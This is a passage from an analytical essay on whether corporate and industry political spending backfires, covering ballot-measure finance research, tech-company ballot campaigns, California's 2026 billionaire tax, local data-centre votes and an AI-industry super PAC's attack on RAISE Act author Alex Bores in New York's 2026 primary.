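But the selection problem could produce the same pattern. Donors may back a candidate who is likely to win in the hope of gaining influence, but *Financing Direct Democracy* (de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser, 2010) points out that nobody can gain influence over the text of a ballot measure. Supporters therefore have little reason to spend on a measure that is sure to pass. They spend when it is in trouble, and because many of those measures fail anyway, the money looks wasted.

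De Figueiredo and colleagues tested this on 329 California ballot measures from 1976 to 2004. When they treated spending as if it were randomly assigned, they found, as earlier studies had, that an extra $1 million from opponents cut a measure's chance of passing by about 4%, while supporters' spending made almost no difference.

They then dropped the 192 measures that the legislature had put on the ballot, which usually had support from both parties, attracted little money and passed 70% of the time. Of the remaining 137 measures, which had qualified through petitions, only 43% passed. They also assumed that each additional dollar had less effect than the one before. Native American tribes, for example, spent $66 million on a single California measure in 1998, and their last million probably achieved less than their second.

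The remaining change dealt with selection directly. Some proposals concentrate their benefits or costs on a small group, which then has a strong reason to spend. De Figueiredo and colleagues used this to predict spending on each measure, then estimated the effect of predicted rather than actual spending. The method works only if concentrated benefits and costs affect the result through spending alone. They may not, since voters could dislike a measure that enriches one industry regardless of spending. But that would make supporters' spending look less effective than it is, so it can't explain the main finding.

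With these corrections, an extra $100,000 from supporters raised a measure's chance of passing by an estimated 1.43%, and the same sum from opponents lowered it by 1.90%. Polls taken during some of the campaigns also moved with both sides' spending.

*Is spending more potent for or against a proposition?* (Stratmann, 2006) reached a similar conclusion by examining television ads on California measures from 2000 to 2004. After accounting for the popularity of each measure and each place's general tendency to vote "yes" or "no", the study found that measures did unusually well where their supporters advertised unusually heavily. Supporters' ads were at least as effective as opponents' ads.

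The strongest evidence that campaigns can decide these votes comes from Oregon. For *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, Rogers and Middleton (2015) worked with a political action committee that was mailing voters across the state about measures on the 2008 ballot. They randomised the mailings by precinct in an experiment involving around 18% of Oregon's households. The mail changed how people voted, and this effect did not depend on changing who turned out. It worked both for and against measures, and the results suggest that two initiatives would have passed without the committee's campaign against them.

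Because of the randomisation, the Oregon result can't be due to money following popular causes. But the sender was an independent committee, and voters may react differently to mail from a company whose business is at stake.

On average, spending on a ballot measure helps the side that spends, probably by more than in a general election for a prominent office. Gerber's doubts about business money still partly hold, because neither California study shows that a disliked company gets the same return as other spenders. The studies are also a poor guide to the largest modern campaigns. Only 2% of campaigns in de Figueiredo and colleagues' data spent $20 million or more in 1980s dollars, so an effect estimated per $100,000 is weak evidence of what a company gets for $200 million. New America's *The Economics of Direct Democracy* concludes that money matters most in getting a measure onto the ballot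 and doesn't reliably determine the result.

### What voters infer from an industry's position

In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing insurance measures. Insurers, trial lawyers and consumer groups had all written proposals, most of them long and technical. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 Los Angeles County voters as they left the polls and published the results in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994).

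Lupia asked voters factual questions about the measures and whether they knew which ones the insurance industry supported. Those who knew very little about the details but knew the industry's position voted much like those who knew the details. Voters who knew neither voted differently from both groups.

Voters used the industry's position as a source cue. A voter who expects insurers to favour higher premiums can reasonably guess, without reading a measure, that it will cost drivers money if insurers support it. The cue is useful because the industry knows its own interests well and has spent money to pursue them.

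Lupia did not randomly decide who learned the industry's position. Voters who knew it may have followed politics more closely or had better-informed friends, which could also explain why they voted like experts. The sample was small and came from one county. Still, the finding fits the experiments on misleading PAC names.

An industry's campaign can backfire because its ads also reveal who is behind them. Suppose a company's ads win over 4,000 voters who would otherwise have opposed it, but also let 30,000 people know for the first time that the company is behind the campaign. If 3,000 of those people switch to the other side for that reason, the company still gains 1,000 votes. If 6,000 switch, it loses 2,000. The campaign breaks even when about 13% of the people who learn the company's position turn against it.

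Once voters know who is paying for a campaign's ads, more ads reveal nothing new about the funder's identity, though they may still persuade. In *Information at the Margin*, Primo makes the related argument that researchers should judge disclosure laws by what they add to the information voters already have. By that reasoning, exposure is most dangerous to a company that voters hadn't noticed.

Knowing a company's position on a ballot measure can also help the company. The voters Lupia studied used the insurance industry's position to work out how a measure would affect them, not simply to punish insurers. People who expect to gain from what a company wants can use the same shortcut to vote with the company.

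In 1988, insurers spent more than $60 million, but their main proposal, a no-fault insurance plan called Proposition 104, won only about a quarter of the vote. Voters narrowly approved Proposition 103, a consumer group's measure to cut premiums, whose backers had spent only a few million dollars. This is one of the better candidates for a backfire because Proposition 103 won with 51% and could have lost if slightly fewer people had known that insurers opposed it. But voters were already angry about premiums, and the insurers' ads may also have taken votes from Proposition 103. Lupia's survey can't separate these effects.

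### Six campaigns compared

Technology companies and their rivals have since fought several expensive ballot campaigns over rules for their own products. The table also includes California's Proposition 40, a tax on billionaires that voters rejected in November 2026. Technology billionaires paid for most of the campaign against it, although it was not a technology rule. The older sums are rounded, and the allies listed are those who sided with the company or the billionaires.

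| Campaign | Its spending | Other side | Ratio | Its share of the vote | Notable allies | What voters stood to lose if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, San Francisco, 2015 | $8 million | Under $1 million | Over 8 to 1 | 55% | The mayor | Income from letting a home |
| Uber and Lyft, Austin, 2016 | Over $8 million | Under $200,000 | Over 40 to 1 | 44% | A former mayor | Both services |
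| Airbnb, Jersey City, 2019 | Over $4 million | Over $1 million | 3 or 4 to 1 | 31% | Local hosts | Income from letting a home |
| Uber, Lyft and delivery apps, California, 2020 | Over $200 million | About $20 million | 10 to 1 | 59% | State NAACP, Mothers Against Drunk Driving | Cheap, quick rides and deliveries |
| Carmakers, Massachusetts, 2020 | About $26 million | About $25 million | About even | 25% | Few outside the industry | Data security, according to carmakers |
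| Opponents of Proposition 40, California, 2026 | $378 million | $33.5 million | 11 to 1 | 53% | The governor, teachers, Planned Parenthood | State revenue, if billionaires left |

The ratio doesn't predict the result. Uber and Lyft had by far the largest advantage in Austin and lost by 12 points.

San Francisco's Proposition F would have capped short-term rentals at 75 nights a year and made it easier for neighbours to sue over violations. About two weeks before the vote, Airbnb put up posters suggesting how public services, including the library, might spend the hotel taxes it collected. Residents found them smug, the national press mocked them, and Airbnb apologised and took them down. The posters may have lost Airbnb some votes, but it had heavily outspent its opponents, and voters rejected the measure by about 11 points.

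Four years later, Airbnb tried to overturn rules that Jersey City's council had just passed, and a group it backed collected enough signatures to force a vote. The city's mayor, Steven Fulop, had welcomed the company in 2015 but now supported the restrictions. Hotel workers and the hotel industry paid for a campaign to keep the rules, and about 69% of voters chose to keep them.

Austin's city council had required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint background checks. Uber and Lyft wrote a replacement that relied on their own checks, gathered signatures to put it on the ballot, and threatened to leave if it failed. They sent so many mailers, texts and calls that residents complained about the volume. Opponents could accurately say that the two companies were trying to write their own rules. Both companies left within days of losing the vote. They returned a year later, after the Texas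 legislature replaced local rules with a statewide law that didn't require fingerprints.

California's Proposition 22 let Uber, Lyft and delivery companies keep treating drivers as independent contractors, with some new benefits, when state law would otherwise have made many of them employees. In August 2020, Uber and Lyft said they were about to suspend rides across the state because a court had ordered them to reclassify their drivers. They kept operating only after an appeals court gave them more time. They also campaigned openly through their own apps. Nearly 59% of voters approved the measure, although the state Democratic Party opposed it.

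Question 1 in Massachusetts gave independent garages access to the data that newer cars send wirelessly to their makers. Parts retailers and repair businesses paid for the "yes" campaign, and General Motors, Toyota, Ford and other carmakers paid for the "no" campaign, so voters couldn't simply oppose whichever side had corporate money. The carmakers warned in ads that strangers could use the data to stalk drivers, but drivers had a more familiar interest in choosing a cheaper garage. Three-quarters of voters voted yes. The carmakers then sued, which delayed enforcement until 2023.

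### How many of these were backfires

Few of these defeats could have left a company with a worse rule than it would have faced without a campaign. Austin's fingerprint requirement was already law when Uber and Lyft campaigned against it, and Jersey City's council had passed its restrictions before Airbnb began collecting signatures. Both rules would have stood if the companies had done nothing.

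The campaigns may also have hurt the companies' reputations or changed how lawmakers behaved, but nobody has measured either effect. Jersey City's mayor could say that more than two-thirds of voters supported the rules, which made them harder to weaken. Uber and Lyft had to choose between leaving a city and showing that their threat to leave was empty, though they soon got the law they wanted from the state.

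Industry spending against a measure proposed by others can backfire if the ads help the measure pass. Massachusetts is the only case in the table where an industry lost such a campaign, and the margin was far too wide for the ads to have decided the result. Voters there had approved an earlier repair law in 2012 by an even larger majority, so the carmakers probably started with much less support than their opponents.

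### A billionaire tax in California

Proposition 40 proposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of people worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for healthcare. The people who would owe the tax funded the campaign against it. That should have made the measure hard to defeat, because its supporters barely needed to explain the funders' motives.

Voters rejected California's wealth tax by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). The healthcare workers' union behind the measure has promised to try again in 2028 if the legislature doesn't find another way to fund healthcare.

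The $378 million also covers two other measures, Propositions 41 and 42, according to Hong (2026), in *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*. Proposition 41 required audits of programmes funded by new special taxes, and Proposition 42 banned new state taxes on personal property, including wealth taxes. Both were meant to undermine Proposition 40.

Lists of top contributors from California's campaign finance regulator (FPPC, 2026) show about $170 million against Proposition 40 and $32 million for it, or roughly five to one. The billionaires' side also put $59 million into Proposition 41 and $159 million into Proposition 42. Because the union's $32 million had to cover all three contests, ten to one fairly describes the whole fight, and five to one understates how badly the union was outspent on the tax itself.

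More than half of the money therefore went to campaigns supporting ballot measures rather than opposing them. Mission Local (2026) reported that in August the committee founded by Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, divided $15 million equally among the three campaigns. Even if voters had approved the tax, a rival measure might have cancelled it. Proposition 42 also passed, according to Hong, and it could block the union's next attempt. A campaign that defeats a rule and makes a similar one harder to pass is close to the opposite of a backfire.

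The name of the main committee against the tax began with doctors, teachers and small businesses and did not mention billionaires. Of the $158.8 million that the FPPC lists from the committee's top contributors, $158.5 million came from Brin's committee. Doctors were real allies, but the California Medical Association gave only $100,000. A Planned Parenthood committee gave about $34,000.

Their support probably helped more than their money. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax early and tried to keep it off the ballot. He also said he supported a national tax on billionaires, which made it harder to accuse him of protecting the rich. That accusation was even harder to make against the California Teachers Association, which opposed the one-time tax while backing its own measure to extend an existing annual tax on high incomes, according to Common Dreams. The FPPC's lists show that the union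 gave that campaign more than $60 million.

The allies disagreed about the tax. The state Democratic Party supported it, as did Bernie Sanders, who held rallies across California in the last weeks. Democratic voters could find endorsements they trusted on either side, so endorsements alone gave them no clear guidance on how to vote.

Opponents also had an argument that the tax would hurt ordinary voters. California relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents, and California Budget Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained* describes the risk that billionaires could leave for good, reducing funds for state services in later years. To limit the damage, the tax would have applied to anyone who was a resident at the start of 2026, but a court challenge was likely. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that Brin and Google's other co-founder,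 Larry Page, had already started cutting ties with the state, which made the threat believable.

ABC News quoted an auto glass technician near Sacramento who wished billionaires had less money but opposed the tax because he didn't think it would work. He agreed with the funders' conclusion even though he resented them. About half of voters in households with incomes under $100,000 supported the tax, so many of them voted the same way as Brin.

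The $378 million may not have decided the vote, because the governor, the teachers and the doctors also opposed the tax, and it might have lost anyway. But the Proposition 40 result shows that voters don't always reject what a resented funder wants, even when everybody knows the funder stands to save billions.

### Costs, allies and threats

Whether voters expected to lose something themselves fits the results better than any other difference among these campaigns. Millions of Californians used Uber or ordered food through an app in 2020. In Jersey City, hardly anyone depended on renting out a home to tourists, and many more people lived next to such a home. In Massachusetts, drivers stood to gain from the rule that the carmakers opposed.

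The same factor may explain a vote in Hood County, Texas, where residents were fighting the noise from a Bitcoin mine owned by the company MARA. They tried to form a city so that they could regulate the mine, but the proposal failed. The Texas Tribune reports that many people there had moved to the countryside partly to escape city regulations. They could have voted against forming a city even if they disliked the mine.

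Austin voters rejected Uber and Lyft's ballot measure even though people there used the apps and the companies said they would leave if it failed. Some voters may have thought the companies were bluffing, or expected other apps to replace them, as several did. Others may have cared more about being told what to do. The prospect of losing a service helps a company only if voters blame the rule for the loss, and many in Austin seem to have blamed the companies.

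Support from credible allies could explain the results about as well. The sitting mayor's side won all three city votes. San Francisco's mayor, Ed Lee, opposed Proposition F, while the mayors of Austin and Jersey City opposed the companies. Governor Newsom was also on the winning side over the billionaire tax. This doesn't prove that the endorsements changed any votes, because politicians may choose the side they expect to win. An endorsement also weakens the source cue, because voters who distrust a company can follow an endorser they trust more. The most useful allies are those who would normally oppose the funder, as the teachers' union would in a fight over taxing the rich.

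Proposition 22 shows that companies can win a ballot measure without the support of the state's main party. The campaign's allies were a mixed group, and opponents attacked the state NAACP's endorsement because a consulting firm run by its president had taken money from the campaign. Being able to reach voters through apps they already used may have helped the companies more than their allies did.

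Industry campaigns that involve threats to leave have both won and lost. Uber and Lyft threatened to leave Austin and lost, then threatened to stop service in California and won. Billionaires had begun leaving California before the tax lost. A threat gives voters evidence that the rule has a downside, but it also gives opponents their best argument that companies are bullying voters. In California, Uber and Lyft could present the shutdown as the consequence of a court order, while in Austin they had chosen to fight over fingerprint checks that other drivers for hire already accepted.

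Six campaigns are too few to establish any of this firmly, especially since companies choose where to campaign. Still, neither money nor dislike of the companies easily explains the different results in Austin and on Proposition 22, since the same two companies heavily outspent their opponents in both.

### Data centres lose almost everywhere

On the day Californians rejected the billionaire tax, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres, and the industry lost all but one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, uses figures from the election reference site Ballotpedia and results gathered by CNBC. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counts 46 losses in 47 measures. Both report that 21 of the votes were in Ohio and that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

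Most of the results were lopsided. By Lundry's count, the side that wanted restrictions won 73% of about 260,000 votes. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of voters opposed AI data centres in an advisory vote in Joliet, Illinois, and that at least 74% voted against them in each of four other Illinois townships.

Voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres in June by 86% to 14%, as CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports. Ballotpedia (2026) found that voters had favoured tighter limits in all four local measures decided by 11 August.

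People objected more strongly to data centres than to weak procedures for approving them. Lundry sorted the November measures by type:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
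| General rules that don't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set a financial condition for data centres seeking tax breaks and passed with 87%. Harwood's proposal, in the last group in the table, would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved large industrial projects. About three-quarters of 430 voters rejected it, so the industry's only victory came from roughly 320 votes on a question that didn't contain the words "data center". The places also differed, and five general measures are too few to show how much of the gap the wording explains.

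These results were terrible for the industry, but where nobody campaigned for data centres, they show that data centres were unpopular, not that spending backfired. Monterey Park's ban had no formal opposition, and the proposed site's developer had said in March that it would stay out of the fight, according to Governing. Staying out didn't save the project, and since nobody ran ads against the ban, the 86% of voters who supported it could hardly have been reacting to industry advertising.

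The council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for a data centre, and residents petitioned for a vote. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still overturned the rezoning. In Ashville, also in Ohio, voters rejected a deal with the developer EdgeConneX that was still active, by about the same margin. A comparison of two towns is weak evidence, but this one gives no sign that having an active company involved made voters angrier.

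No data centre developer appears to have spent nearly as much on any of these votes as Airbnb or Uber did on theirs. But the published counts cover results, not campaign spending, and local committees file their reports in many different offices, so a large campaign in one town could have escaped national attention. Until someone collects those filings, nobody can say whether data centres did better or worse where developers spent more.

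The cost of advertising probably didn't keep developers away. The average measure drew about 5,500 votes, and the side that wanted restrictions won by about 2,500. At $200 per net vote, a figure Hewitt and colleagues took from research on television ads, closing that gap would cost around half a million dollars, a tiny fraction of the $6 billion project proposed for Wilmington or the $1 billion data centre that Meta plans in Piqua, Ohio. The actual cost would be much higher, because ads win over the least committed voters first and no ordinary campaign converts a quarter of an electorate. Developers may have concluded that they couldn't win however much they spent, or feared that a large campaign would make things worse. Either would be a sensible reason not to campaign, but would leave researchers without the evidence they need.

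Some business groups tried to keep the question from voters. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, they sued to stop a measure requiring voter approval for large tax-funded development districts, but a judge refused to block it, according to WUWM. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that the measure passed in April by 66% to 34%. The groups lost clearly, but by a smaller margin than in most places where nobody sued. In Marana, Arizona, developers went to court over a petition against a rezoning that would have allowed a data centre.

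Concern about higher prices also worked against data centres, because people living near a planned one expect to pay more if it is approved. The same concern had helped the winning campaigns in California, where Uber riders expected a company defeat to raise what they paid. In a survey paid for by OpenAI, voters' most common worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, at 23%, ahead of harms from AI, at 15%. A developer can promise tax revenue, but that is harder to notice than a monthly bill.

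Union members are the industry's one group of plausible local allies. Levy's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* reports that they often defend data centres at crowded council meetings, answering complaints in a way that technology executives and developers rarely do. Builders who live in the town can speak about jobs without sounding like a distant company. Their support hasn't been enough so far. In Piqua, voters recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported Meta's project, so officials elsewhere may hesitate to become allies of the kind Airbnb had in San Francisco.

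## Public attention and the New York race over AI rules

Data centre developers mostly kept quiet before the local votes they lost in 2026. An industry that can easily afford to advertise may still have good reason to keep quiet, because business tends to do best when few people are paying attention.

### Why business prefers a small audience

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider made the classic version of this argument in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He compared politics to a fight that draws a crowd. Onlookers usually outnumber the fighters, so the result depends less on who is stronger than on how many onlookers join in and which side they take. The side that is winning in private therefore wants to keep onlookers out, while the losing side wants to bring them in. Companies usually have more money and expertise than their opponents when negotiating with officials over a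 technical rule, so they tend to do better in private.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) applied a similar idea to fights over company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Culpepper argued that the power of business depends on salience, which is how much voters think about an issue and weigh it when they vote. Few voters care about takeover law, so legislators deferred to managers who knew the subject, and managers mostly got the rules they wanted. They had more trouble over executive pay, which the press covered heavily and which angered voters.

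Takeovers and pay differ in more than how much public attention they get, and an issue may attract press coverage partly because an industry is already losing. Culpepper also studied lawmaking, not advertising. Still, his argument suggests a dilemma for any industry that wants to advertise against a rule, because its ads have to reach people who may support the rule.

Suppose 70 in every 100 voters would favour a rule if they thought about it, but only ten are paying attention. If those ten divide in the same proportions, lawmakers face seven supporters and three opponents, a gap of four. Now suppose an industry campaign raises the number paying attention to 60. With the same split, there are 42 supporters and 18 opponents, a gap of 24. To shrink the gap back to four, the ads would have to convert ten of the 42 supporters. At the average effect that Kalla and Broockman found for ballot measures,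 3.2 points, they would convert about two.

If only 30 in 100 voters favoured the rule, the same campaign would help the industry without changing anyone's mind. Publicity can therefore help business. Uber and the opponents of California's billionaire tax both won heavily publicised campaigns because enough of the public ended up on their side.

### Attacking on another subject

An industry that expects voters to favour a rule can attack the rule's author on other grounds. In 2024 Fairshake, the crypto industry's political network, spent about $10 million on ads against Katie Porter, a Democratic Senate candidate in California. The ads focused on her character and donors and didn't mention cryptocurrency, and crypto regulation stayed obscure to voters.

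This approach can remove a politician, but it doesn't make the rule less popular. It also conflicts with another common aim, frightening other politicians. They will be frightened only if they know why the industry attacked, so the industry has to reveal its motive, and reporters and the target can then tell voters. Leading the Future ran into this problem in New York.

### The RAISE Act and its author

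Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman from Manhattan's Upper East Side with a master's degree in computer science, co-wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The act requires major AI developers to tell the state about serious safety incidents and to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks, which Newsday (2026) describes as those that could injure more than 50 people. One example is an AI system helping someone engineer a new virus.

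The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to her changes. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The industry had lobbied against the original bill while few voters were following it, so this part of the story fits Culpepper's account well.

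The more public part of the fight began in September 2025, when Representative Jerry Nadler announced his retirement from New York's 12th District, which covers Midtown Manhattan and the neighbourhoods on both sides of Central Park. The district is so Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides who wins the seat. Bores entered the race in October. In November, before Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, Leading the Future named him as its first target.

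Three other candidates became serious contenders. Micah Lasher, also a state assemblyman, had once worked for Nadler, who endorsed him in February 2026. Jack Schlossberg was a social media personality and a grandson of President Kennedy. George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, was running to get President Trump impeached.

### What the ads said

Leading the Future's ads mainly attacked Bores over a former job, not AI rules. He had worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, a data analysis company that supplies software to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The ads used that job to link him to ICE, which is deeply unpopular with Manhattan Democrats. Bores says he quit because of Palantir's work on immigration enforcement.

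Representative Dan Goldman's campaign used the same line of attack in the neighbouring 10th District. It bought a search ad headed "Can you trust Brad Lander - Ties to Palantir and ICE", according to City & State NY's *Goldman trails Lander by 5 points in supportive super PAC poll* (2026). Goldman presumably chose that charge because he expected Democrats to respond to it, and Leading the Future probably chose it for the same reason. Goldman lost badly despite the attack.

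Joe Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future, co-founded Palantir. Viewers who knew this had good reason to doubt that the group really objected to Bores's old job there.

AI money came up in the campaign. By June, a commercial from Think Big, the network's super PAC for Democratic races, was calling Bores "bought and sold" by corporate interests. Bores's campaign also mocked mailings that it said used words from online arguments about AI, such as "doomer", that most recipients would never have heard.

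### How Bores used the attack

Bores made the network's motive central to his campaign. He told Newsday that the race had begun with "AI megadonors pledging $10 million to stop me" after he passed a strong safety law. By late November 2025, when few voters could have seen an ad, he was arguing that the attack had backfired.

Bores's supporters bought ads on the same theme. *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* (Izaguirre, 2026) describes a commercial break during the debate on 4 June in which three of the five ads were about him. One was the "bought and sold" ad. In another, a robotic voice introduced itself as an AI super PAC that Trump's megadonors had funded to destroy Bores. When the debate resumed, Bores said he was "terrifying to Trump's megadonors".

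The mention of Trump probably mattered as much as the mention of AI. Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026), a February poll for Public First, found that 89% of likely primary voters disapproved of Trump. In AARP's (2026) survey of Democrats aged 50 and over, 49% chose threats to democracy as their most important issue, from a list that didn't include AI. Several of Leading the Future's donors had given heavily to Trump, so voters who turned against its ads may have been objecting to Trump's donors rather than to AI money as such.

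The attack also helped Bores raise money. Supporters on AI safety forums cited it when urging readers to donate. His campaign had raised about $3.7 million by 3 June, more than Lasher's $2.6 million but less than Schlossberg or Conway had raised. As of February, only 12% of his contributions had come from inside the district, and most had come from outside New York City. That fits Bouton and colleagues' finding that small donors send money to prominent contests far from home, though people who cared about AI safety might have given to Bores anyway because he wrote the RAISE Act.

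### What the polls can show

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". No earlier public poll is available to support this claim, which would otherwise be strong evidence. The first dates from February 2026, about three months after the network named him as its target.

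The table below lists eleven public polls, many of them paid for by campaigns or interest groups. Schoen Cooperman conducted Leading the Future's poll and had also polled the race earlier in February. GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026) reported a poll for Conway's campaign. Honan's *Polling Results* (2026) reported a survey for the Grand Penn Community Alliance, which was mainly interested in the rebuilding of Penn Station. The television station PIX11 sponsored Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling* (2026). Neither Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) nor a May poll by Tavern Research has a known sponsor.

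| Dates in 2026 | Paid for by | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February | Probably Leading the Future | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% |
| 22–25 February | Leading the Future | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| 25 February–2 March | Conway's campaign | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% |
| 26–27 February | Public First | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| 9–13 March | Unknown (Hart) | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% |
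| 16–22 April | Grand Penn Community Alliance | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% |
| 6–9 May | Unknown (Hart) | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| 11–15 May | Unknown (Tavern) | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% |
| 12–14 May | Unknown (GQR) | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% |
| 16–17 May | PIX11 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% |
| 27 May–1 June | AARP (over-50s only) | 21% | 32% | 9% | 13% |
| **23 June, result** | | **35%** | **39%** | **11%** | **6%** |

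Polls taken within a few days of each other in late February put Bores at 11% to 20%, a gap too wide to be chance. Public First's published questionnaire lists Bores first and Lasher second, which may have helped both if voters heard the names in that order. But the Hart poll two weeks later also had Bores at 19%, so Public First's number wasn't obviously wrong.

Comparing polls by the same firm avoids some of this problem. Between March and May, Bores rose by two points in Hart's polls and Lasher by six. In GQR's, Bores rose by 15 and Lasher by 12, partly because fewer voters were undecided. The AI industry wasn't attacking Lasher, yet he gained about as much as Bores. Both seem to have benefited from Schlossberg's decline. Bores's rise is therefore weak evidence that the attack helped him, although Lasher had his own advantages, including Nadler's endorsement.

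The polls contain better evidence that voters noticed the attack. In Public First's survey, 80% had heard at least a little about Bores lately, and 56% described what they had heard as mostly negative, compared with 9% who said mostly positive. Bores and Lasher each had a 25% favourable rating, but 19% viewed Bores unfavourably, compared with 9% for Lasher. Hart found a similar gap in March, but in its poll Bores led Lasher by 38% to 24% among voters familiar with all four main candidates. People who followed the race closely may have discounted the ads, or they may have been inclined to like Bores anyway.

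Voters also split by age and sex. In Public First's poll, Bores had 31% among those aged 45 and under and 10% among those over 65, who also viewed him more unfavourably. In Emerson's May poll, he led Lasher by eight points among men and trailed him by nine among women. Older people watch more television, so the age gap could mean that the ads worked. It could equally reflect the appeal of a 35-year-old former software worker to people his own age.

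Public polls gave little indication of who would win. Bores led by one to four points in three of the four May polls that covered all ages. In the fourth and latest, Lasher led by two points, with 32% of voters undecided. Lasher won by 4,303 votes, 41,940 to 37,637.

### Who spent how much

News reports give quite different totals for outside spending, mainly because they count different groups on different dates. The amount spent against Bores is the least disputed. Newsday reported $7.6 million shortly before the primary, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported roughly $8 million afterwards. After his defeat, Bores said it was "over $10 million", according to Moore (2026) in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*. His figure is close to the amount he said the network had pledged, rather than the amount it had reported spending.

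Estimates of spending for Bores grew quickly as the vote approached. In early March, by Transformer's count, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million against Bores and the Public First network had spent $602,208 for him. By early June, several groups had spent about $6.5 million helping him. After the primary, NOTUS reported that the Public First network alone had spent about $13 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts spending by all the groups that favoured AI safety rules at $19 million.

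These last two figures are compatible. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged another $3.5 million. Smaller sums came from groups such as Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC that teachers' unions and others funded to offset the attack. If Larsen's side spent most of his pledge, the total was above $15 million even without the smaller groups, so a range of $15 million to $19 million is reasonable.

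A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million promoting Lasher, who had worked for Bloomberg when he was mayor. The three sums of outside spending came to more than $300 per vote cast. About $18 million went toward praising Lasher or attacking Bores, roughly the same amount as was spent supporting Bores.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have paid for election ads in the race, so calling the two sides "Anthropic and OpenAI" is convenient but misleading. Brad Carson of Public First told Newsday that the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything.

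### Did the attack cost Bores votes?

Leading the Future backed nobody in the primary, so backlash in the strict sense, where offended voters punish the attacker's preferred candidate, hardly applies. The attack backfired electorally only if it gained Bores more votes through counter-mobilisation than it lost him through persuasion.

The earlier estimate of $200 per net vote is not useful in a race this expensive, because at that rate $8 million would have taken 40,000 votes from Bores, more than he received. A simpler test assumes that a dollar spent for Bores moved as many votes as a dollar spent against him. Under that assumption, the attack backfired if it provoked more than $8 million of the spending on his side, which is 42% of the total if the groups supporting him spent $19 million and 53% if they spent $15 million.

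The true threshold is probably higher. If much of the money for Bores would have come anyway, the extra money provoked by the attack paid for ads in a market already full of them and probably won fewer votes per dollar. The attack could then have provoked well over half of the money and still hurt Bores on balance.

The people involved disagree about how much of the spending for Bores was a response to the attack on him. Larsen said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said his group had predicted "from day one" that Anthropic, its investors and groups it funds would spend millions on Bores. The attack probably gained Bores votes if most donors were like Larsen, but if Vlasto is right, little of the money was a response and the attack probably cost him votes.

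The choice of alternative also matters. If Leading the Future had existed but had not opposed Bores, Public First would probably still have supported him because he wrote the RAISE Act, though with less money. Public First might not have existed at all without Leading the Future. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's support for AI legislation.

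### The case that it backfired

Journalists who covered the campaign were divided on the spending's effect. Izaguirre wrote before the vote that it "seemed to elevate" Bores, while Moore wrote afterwards that it was unclear whether the attention had brought him closer to winning. Proving that the spending backfired with voters would require a reliable poll from before November 2025 and a good estimate of how Bores, a well-qualified but little-known assemblyman, would have done without the attack. Even without it, he would surely have gained some support as voters got to know him.

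The result also did little for Leading the Future's policy aims, because Lasher favoured much the same rules as the candidate it had targeted. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a pause on building data centres. Carson said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way". In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either. As in the Italian experiments on negative campaigning, a candidate outside the fight gained.

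Bores would still have had more influence on AI rules than a new member who merely votes for them, because he knows the subject unusually well and would have made it his speciality. Kovacevich thinks Public First wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". Whether Leading the Future lost anything on policy depends on who would have won without its attack on Bores. If Lasher would have won anyway, the attack didn't change who won the seat, but it made Bores nationally known and brought new donors into the fight for AI rules. Proving this kind of backfire would require tracking whether those donors keep giving now that Bores has lost.

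### The case that it worked

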